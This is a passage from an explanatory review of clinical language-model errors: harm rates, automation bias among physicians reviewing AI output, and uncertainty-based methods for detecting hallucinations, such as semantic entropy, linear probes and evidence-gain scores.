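Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one of each severity, and a model recommends only the mild and moderate ones. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is (1 + 8)/(1 + 8 + 24), or 27%, and its F1 is 43%. Without the weights, recall would be 67%. The scoring therefore heavily penalises a model for omitting the most important action, even if every action it recommends is appropriate.

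#### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The main comparison, run mostly in May and June 2026, covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for recommending nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant difference among them.

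Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so 37% is also the share of cases with an action that would be severely harmful to leave out. Omissions made up more than 80% of the systems' severe errors, so although the weakest system, with a rate of 24.6%, was better than no advice, it probably missed a vital action in more than half of the cases that had one. The best system probably did so in fewer than one in ten.

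All the systems did worse on the variants, although the changes should not have affected their advice. The clinical tools' performance dropped less than the general models'. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because their developers had already given them tailored instructions.

The researchers also tested some of the cases by hand in the products themselves. Wherever they had both results, the product scored lower by hand than in automated testing through its programming interface. The two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the published scores may overstate how well the ordinary product performs for a doctor.

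#### Strict scoring of unstated actions

A language model grades the advice, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. But it often counts an action as missing when the advice implies it without stating it. For example, a specialist might understand that starting a drug that can damage the kidneys means regular blood tests, but the grader could still record the tests as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect an adviser to spell out. Wu and colleagues accept that "error" may be the wrong word for some omissions, since they would cause harm only if a clinician treated the advice as complete.

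This strictness probably raises the measured harm for every system. It affects the ranking less, which barely changed when the researchers removed any one category, such as counselling. It also makes the comparison with doing nothing somewhat unfair to the models, because some of the actions they are counted as omitting were only left unstated, whereas an adviser that recommends nothing really does omit everything.

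The percentages don't measure how often real patients were injured. The cases came from outpatients whose doctors were puzzled enough to ask a specialist, so the cases are harder than the average visit but less urgent than most hospital admissions.

#### Physicians with and without a chatbot

In the randomized part of the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources without AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, a few unusually able doctors can't account for the result.

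Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger between physicians who used it and those who didn't, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models working alone. Sending the chatbot more messages made no measurable difference to the score.

The transcripts suggest that the gain was modest partly because physicians often left out of their plans appropriate actions that the chatbot had suggested. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the chatbot had missed. The researchers calculated that adding all of the chatbot's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved alone. But a physician who accepted every recommendation would also accept any that were badly wrong, so the calculation is better read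 as an upper limit than as advice.

#### Models that review other models

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could catch their own and each other's errors. They had a model revise its own answer, a second model revise the first one's answer, and one model combine several independent answers. Any gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a badly ordered group could do worse than a single model.

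Reviewing a different model's answer improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another missed. The gain is useful but small. The tests with planted details showed that different models sometimes make errors on the same questions, and a second model won't reliably catch those errors.

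#### A lower rate from African primary care

The 3.4% rate of false content in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* looks low beside these figures. In that study, 83% of the responses fully addressed the clinical issues in the doctor's initial notes. In 14 of the 50 faulty responses, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. In one, it took "FGC" (fair general condition) to mean "female genital circumcision". In eight other faulty responses, it misinterpreted a measurement, for instance by calling an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A local clinician would probably recognise the mistake, but it could mislead one who had just arrived from the coast.

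The 3.4% covers false content but not missing actions, which caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM. It therefore doesn't show that this system was safer than the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

### General and medical models

Models fine-tuned on medical text have a worse record than the retrieval-based clinical tools that did well in NOHARM. The current version of *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks that test reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The medical models, which included Google's MedGemma, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

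The medical group contained only four models, and differences in size or age could explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that medical fine-tuning can make a model treat almost anything as a real drug. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model is safer because it has a medical name or medical training.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering, known as *chain-of-thought prompting*, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers without a hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. In the CREOLA study, however, a chain-of-thought prompt that first extracted facts made notes much worse. The results may differ because the tasks do. Reasoning can help a model reject a false answer to a question, but when a model writes a note, listing the facts first gives it an extra opportunity to lose or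 distort what the patient said.

Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% to faulty reasoning about cause or time. The rest had other causes, such as gaps in knowledge. The project's earlier test on 20 published hospital cases had found a similar weakness in five models from 2024. Hallucination rates reached 24.6% for putting events in order and 18.7% for interpreting laboratory results, though two of the models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not hallucinate when suggesting diagnoses. In one case, a model left out a markedly raised lactate level, a sign that the patient's tissues lacked oxygen. A good diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the model has reported the facts of the case correctly.

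The project also surveyed clinicians and researchers between September and December 2024. Of those who answered, 91.8% had come across a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought such an error could harm a patient. The paper gives the number of respondents as 70, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some probably skipped these questions. The survey can't show how often errors occurred, because someone who saw one in a thousand answers would reply the same way as someone who saw one every day.

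### Why the rates can't be compared directly

| Study | System | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 version | Sentences in the note | 1.47% unsupported |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 version | Sentences in the transcript | 3.45% omitted |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Whole summaries | 42% with a fabrication, 47% with an omission |
| Bodanki and colleagues, via Yesil Science | Epic's built-in tool | Single claims | 11.79% flagged |
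| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* | Decision support tool | Responses | 3.4% with false content |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 models and 4 clinical tools | Patient cases | 2.9–24.6% with potential for severe harm |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 general and 4 medical models | Test answers | Median of 23.4% (general) and 48.7% (medical) with a hallucination |

A rate per sentence can rank two tools in the wrong order. Suppose one tool writes 10-sentence notes with one major error per note, and another writes 50-sentence notes with two. The second tool has the lower rate per sentence, 4% against 10%, but puts twice as many major errors into each patient's chart. A developer could lower the rate further by adding harmless sentences.

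Omission rates have a different problem. The 3.45% in the CREOLA study is a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. The rate would be higher as a share of clinically relevant sentences, but the study doesn't report how many there were. NOHARM avoids this problem by listing in advance what each answer should include, but its results then depend on how long the list is and how strictly the grader reads the answer.

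A rate per case also depends on which cases the researchers chose. Simple questions offer few opportunities for a severe error, so a system could have a low rate on routine visits and a much higher one on the consultations in NOHARM. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the same rules apply to everyone. The finding that leading models outscored assisted physicians on the same 100 cases is therefore more informative than the gap between 3.4% in one study and 24.6% in another.

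## Why clinicians accept wrong output

The usual safeguard against a model's errors is a clinician who reads the output before acting on it. Researchers test this safeguard by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the clinician corrects. Clinicians miss a large share of the planted errors, even after training in how models go wrong. They also reject much correct advice, which can harm patients just as much.

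### A trial with planted diagnostic errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

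Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with faulty advice.

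These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because the second group also received sound advice in three cases. If they did as well on those three as the first group did, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

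The comparison group had error-free AI advice, and nobody in the trial worked without AI. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the second group getting less correct advice. If correct advice adds 10 points to the score on a case, replacing it in three of the six cases with advice that neither helps nor misleads would lower the average by 5 points. The trial can't separate this loss from the harm done when a physician abandons a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

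The trial also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, that the trial therefore can't show whether training helps, only that this training didn't prevent the effect. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a warning to the advice.

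In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from a colleague also misleads clinicians, and that the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, supports the comparison. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

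The reply is a good objection to treating AI as a uniquely dangerous adviser. But it doesn't show that human review is a reliable safeguard, since the physicians still missed many of the errors. Far more doctors also consult a model than any one colleague, so a mistake the model makes consistently can reach many more patients.

### Draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how well physicians catch AI errors in a more routine task, answering patient messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages, all with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and each of these four got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts,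 and only one physician dealt with all four.

According to Epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They edited roughly another 22% to 32% without fixing the error. Editing a draft is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it, because a physician can improve the tone of a reply and leave in the wrong advice.

After the test, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Every message came with a draft, so the study did not measure how many errors the same physicians would have made when writing replies themselves.

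### Earlier evidence from mammography

Clinicians accepted wrong output from machines before language models came into use. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

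| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more suspicious than it was. Sánchez notes that the suggestions' error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often such advice misleads them at work.

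Qazi and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues compared good advice with bad, but neither study included unaided readers. A 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews did make that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI's prompts. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that some wrong output makes clinicians perform worse than they would without AI.

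The AI had failed to mark these cancers, and the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Clinicians may treat omissions from a record summary in the same way and assume that a problem missing from the summary is missing from the record.

### Why readers stop checking

Clinicians may accept wrong output because a run of correct answers has led them to trust the system. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with 10 correct suggestions to make the system seem credible. In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, they worry that radiologists who have come to trust such a system might "stop critically engaging with the AI results". Every group saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect those suggestions caused.

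Clinicians' attention might fade because checking turns up so few errors. If 15 statements in every 1,000 are wrong, a clinician who checks 50 has a 47% chance of finding no error. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking 1,000 statements takes about five and a half hours, or 22 minutes per error. If a better model makes only 5 errors per 1,000 statements, the time rises to 67 minutes per error. A busy clinician may reasonably decide to check less as the model improves, and will then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

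*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that users defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Sánchez contrasts a mark on a scan, which a radiologist can check by looking at the marked spot, with a suggested diagnosis, which takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to reach.

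In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described similar pressures. They often needed help because general practice covers so many fields, and they often had no colleague to ask. Some also said that fluent answers are persuasive. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three acknowledged a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a model's output.

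Checking draft replies takes effort too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-written replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. Physicians who want to save time then have to accept more of the text unedited.

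The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes per case, so their trial doesn't show whether more time would have helped. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. A tired doctor probably also checks a model's output less carefully, but the survey wasn't about AI.

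### How many errors remain after review

The number of errors left after review is the number the model makes multiplied by the share that the reader misses. Suppose a model makes 15 errors per 1,000 statements, which is close to the rate of unsupported sentences that Asgari and colleagues found in notes. If the reader misses 40% of them,

15 × 0.40 = 6 errors per 1,000 statements remain.

The notes in that study averaged 29 sentences, so this would mean about one uncorrected error in every six notes. If readers missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians did with the draft replies, 10 per 1,000 would remain.

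Even the first figure is probably too optimistic if the 40% comes from errors that are easier to spot than the model's own. A reader catches an error by knowing better, and the topics on which a model fails are often ones that doctors find hard too. Suppose that for 5 of the 15 errors the reader has the same gap in knowledge as the model and so misses 90% of them. The reader still misses 40% of the other 10. The number remaining is then

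5 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.40 = 8.5 errors per 1,000 statements.

#### Evidence that doctors and models fail on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. The physicians, who worked without the models, left the correct diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time. In cases where a model left it off, the physicians did so 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

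The strongest model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases. If the model and the physicians made their errors independently, both would have missed it in 0.34 × 0.49, or about 17% of cases. The study's figures imply that both missed it in about 24%. The rate could be higher when physicians review the model's output, because they see its wrong answer and may be drawn towards it.

Still, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. For every model, adding one physician's list gave better results than the model alone, partly because the two seldom made the same wrong first choice. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the cases may have been harder than everyday ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current practice. The study shows that human review has value, but less than it would have if doctors and models failed independently.

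Engineers met the same problem in a 1986 experiment, described by Amoei and colleagues, with 27 independently written versions of one computer program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had already given a reason to expect this, as some inputs are harder for every program. In medicine, a patient with an unusual presentation may be such an input. Models may also learn doctors' habitual mistakes from the text doctors write.

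A tool's accuracy doesn't show how often it errs on the same cases as clinicians. Amoei and colleagues point out that one of two equally accurate models may go wrong on the cases clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. They propose that hospitals measure this overlap by recording the clinician's unaided answer and the model's answer on the same cases. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

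#### When the model copies the doctor

A clinician and a model can also make the same error because one has seen the other's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to compare its analysis with the clinician's. Sometimes the model answered first, and sometimes the clinician did and pasted the answer in with the case.

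In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% of the time when it went second, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answer. A doctor who shares a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may take agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. Clinicians can avoid this by writing down their diagnosis first and keeping it out of the prompt.

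### Ignoring good advice

When clinicians reject correct advice, the error is harder to notice than when they accept wrong advice, because the final decision looks like ordinary medical judgement. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

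*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows rejected advice more clearly. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians in China diagnosed 40 rare diseases from written cases, then diagnosed the same cases again after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions. The model's main diagnosis was correct in 36 of the 40 cases. The suggestions raised average accuracy from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

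Even so, of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 437 were wrong both before and after the physician saw the suggestions. The four cases that the model got wrong can account for at most 168 of these (4 cases × 42 physicians). In at least 269 instances, a physician kept a wrong diagnosis or switched to another wrong one with the correct diagnosis on the screen. That is at least 38% of the wrong first answers that the model's main diagnosis could have corrected. Some of these answers may have been close, since the grading counted overly broad diagnoses as wrong.

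No physician in this study switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, as may the researchers' warning that the suggestions might be incorrect. But the model's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, so the physicians had few chances to be misled. Committing to an answer first could also make it easier for doctors to dismiss good advice.

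NOHARM's physicians likewise left out appropriate actions that their chatbot had suggested. A trial in routine care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the two groups' notes would also be similar if physicians had ignored the chatbot, including when it was right.

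Everett and colleagues were more successful at getting physicians to use good advice. Their system showed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician and criticised each diagnosis. The trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and scores rose from 75% without AI to 82% when the model answered second and 85% when it answered first. The display may explain the greater success, though only 8% of the participants had never used generative AI before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. When the clinician answered first, consulting the model improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

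General advice to trust models less would prevent some of the harm in those 12 cases but also lose some of the gains in the 52. In the study by Li and colleagues, a physician who accepted every main suggestion would have scored 90%, better than the average of either group. The same policy would have done very badly in Qazi and colleagues' trial, where half of the recommendations contained planted errors. How much to trust a tool depends on how often it is wrong on similar cases, and a clinician reading a single answer usually can't know that.

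## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

A model's own uncertainty may help a clinician judge whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Signs of uncertainty include the probabilities the model assigns to words, the confidence it states, and how much its answers vary when asked the same question again. Researchers turn these signals into an *uncertainty score*, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Most of these methods need no reference text, but they can miss errors when the model's uncertainty is low.

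### Ranking and calibration

A useful uncertainty score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

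Calibration is a separate matter. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by their stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are correct, and 40 answers at 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

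A confidence score can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the stated confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Word-piece probabilities

The simplest score for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token when writing it. The score is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls. *Token entropy*, −Σ p log p, also accounts for the alternatives by summing over every token the model could have written at that point.

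An answer has many tokens, so their scores need combining. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, describe two common methods, averaging the scores and taking the maximum. The choice matters in medicine, where one wrong digit can make a sentence dangerous. Suppose a sentence has 30 tokens, of which 29 have a probability of 99% and the dose has a probability of 50%. The average score is 0.033, about the same as if every token had a probability of 97%. The maximum is 0.69, which reveals the doubtful dose. But the maximum can also be high because the model split its probability between "daily" and "each day", which mean the same thing.

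Multiple-choice exams avoid both problems, since the whole answer is one letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They compared the probability of the chosen letter (the token probability) with the model's stated confidence. Depending on the model, the AUROC was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence and 0.7 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both measures. Token probability also outperformed stated confidence on exams in Chinese and French, although its AUROC was only 0.56 and 0.59 for two small models on the exam from mainland China.

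### Confidence stated in words

A system can give the model a question and a proposed answer and ask how sure it is that the answer is correct, usually as a number from 0 to 100. The model writes this number the way it writes any other text, so the number may reflect how people usually talk about confidence more than the chance of an error.

Models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o gave a high confidence rating to 165 of its 166 correct answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A nurse who checked only the low-confidence answers would have found 4 of the 71 errors.

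Newer models are better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
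| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The average calibration error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of a few hundredths by chance, so the smallest figures may be mostly noise, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the best and worst specialties. A hospital that knows only a model's overall calibration could therefore trust it too much in some departments.

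Stated confidence works less well on medical images, at least in the models tested so far. According to *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), every model tested was overconfident, and using larger models did not fix this. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of two small models. On MedXpertQA, a set of questions that require multi-step clinical reasoning, their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

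A variant called *P(True)* combines stated confidence with token probabilities. The system asks the model whether an answer is correct and, instead of reading the reply, compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("Yes") ÷ (p("Yes") + p("No"))

This gives a finer scale than a written number, since models asked for a percentage mostly answer in multiples of five.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

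A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. The simplest measure of this is *self-consistency*, the share of repeated answers that agree with the original. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version that allows for differences in wording. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D.

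The method takes one question as input and produces one score in four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with the normal randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other.
3. The software works out p(c), the probability of each cluster c, by adding up the probabilities of the answers in it. If those are unavailable, it uses the share of the answers that fall in the cluster.
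4. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a doctor asks for the usual dose of methotrexate for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. Of ten sampled answers, seven say 15 mg once a week, in various wordings, two say 15 mg once a day, and one says 7.5 mg once a week. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

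in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. If all ten answers said 15 mg once a day, there would be one cluster with probability 1, and the entropy would be −(1 × log 1) = 0. The most dangerous set of answers would get the most reassuring score.

The clustering has to suit the question. "Once a week" and "every seven days" belong in the same cluster, while "once a week" and "once a day" belong in different ones even though they differ by one word. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm in which the method separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year.

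In the 2024 tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without clustering by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The models are now old, and only one of the five question sets, on life sciences, was close to medicine. The researchers withheld the passages containing the answers because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. A model summarizing a patient record has the source text, so these results may not apply to that task.

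The method seems to work less well on medical questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested it on small recent models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC was 0.884 on trivia, 0.737 on biomedical questions and 0.688 on a medical question set. With Qwen3 4B, it fell from 0.844 on trivia to 0.648 on the medical set.

Long documents take more work to check, because two versions of a note will agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of little-known people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. Checking a visit note with dozens of claims this way would require hundreds of extra answers.

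### Classifiers that read internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score for how likely a statement is to be correct. Developers train the probe on statements already labelled true or false. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model to score a statement.

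Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes on four small open models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook versions of new questions. These probes beat self-consistency by 6 to 11 points, although the self-consistency test used only three repeated answers. On the two larger models, P(True) did about as well as the probe and required no training.

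The probes worked fairly well on new specialties, where the AUROC fell by 0.03, and on new writing styles, where it fell by about 0.10. Clinical shorthand was the hardest style, which is a drawback for hospital use. The drop was larger on other exams, at 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA, where the AUROC ended up between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting MedMCQA's questions in MedQA's format did not help. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is the way the exam's wrong options are written. If so, the probes had partly learned to recognise one exam's style of wrong answer.

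The probes were also poorly calibrated. Their raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.341, which rescaling reduced to 0.135. The probes also tended to reject correct sentences that contained a negation, and clinical notes contain many negations ("no chest pain", "denies fever"). Exam writers wrote all the wrong answers, so the study can't show how well a probe would catch a model's own errors.

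### Probabilities with and without the evidence

Other methods measure how much the evidence changes the model's probabilities. If a summary says that a patient takes metoprolol, a heart drug, that word should be much more likely with the patient's record in the model's input than without it. If the probability is the same either way, the model probably produced the word because such summaries often contain it.

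Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, apply this to discharge summaries. They run a finished summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without. For each token they calculate

log p(token with the record) − log p(token without the record)

If the record raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 1% to 60%, the difference in log probability is log 60, or about 4.1. If the probability stays at 1%, the difference is zero. A classifier combines this difference with hundreds of other measurements, such as the scores of neighbouring words, and gives every token an uncertainty score. The method works on finished text, so the summary can come from any model or from a doctor.

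The researchers used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a model. Two medical experts had marked every unsupported passage in them. Because so few tokens were unsupported, the main measure was AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), which is roughly the average positive predictive value as the detector flags more tokens. Flagging tokens at random gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsupported tokens.

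On the doctors' summaries, where 7.3% of tokens were unsupported, the best version scored 0.60, while the strongest of eight older methods scored 0.09 with the same model. On the model-written summaries, where 2.05% were unsupported, the best version scored 0.31 and the best older method 0.21. The second result is more relevant to AI tools, but it is much weaker and is based on only about 114 unsupported passages. The method processed 100 summaries in less than 20 minutes, while semantic entropy took seven to eight hours.

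For questions about medical images, the evidence to remove is the image. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, call their method CEBaG. The model answers once, and the software then scores that answer twice, with the image and without it. The *evidence gain*, G, is

G = log p(answer with image) − log p(answer without image)

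and the final score is

CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G| ÷ L)

where L is the number of tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities with the image present. A high σ means that the model was sure of some tokens and unsure of others. For a four-token answer with σ = 0.5 and G = 2, the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2/4) = 0.75.

CEBaG had the best AUROC in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test set, averaging 0.679 compared with 0.574 for semantic entropy. Most of this performance came from σ, which scored 0.670 without the comparison between image and no image. That comparison may add little because the formula ignores the sign of G, so an image that strongly supports the answer raises the suspicion score as much as one that contradicts it. Another model supplied the labels, counting any answer with less than a perfect grade as a hallucination, and the researchers say the method still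 needs to be checked against clinicians' labels.

### Conformal prediction

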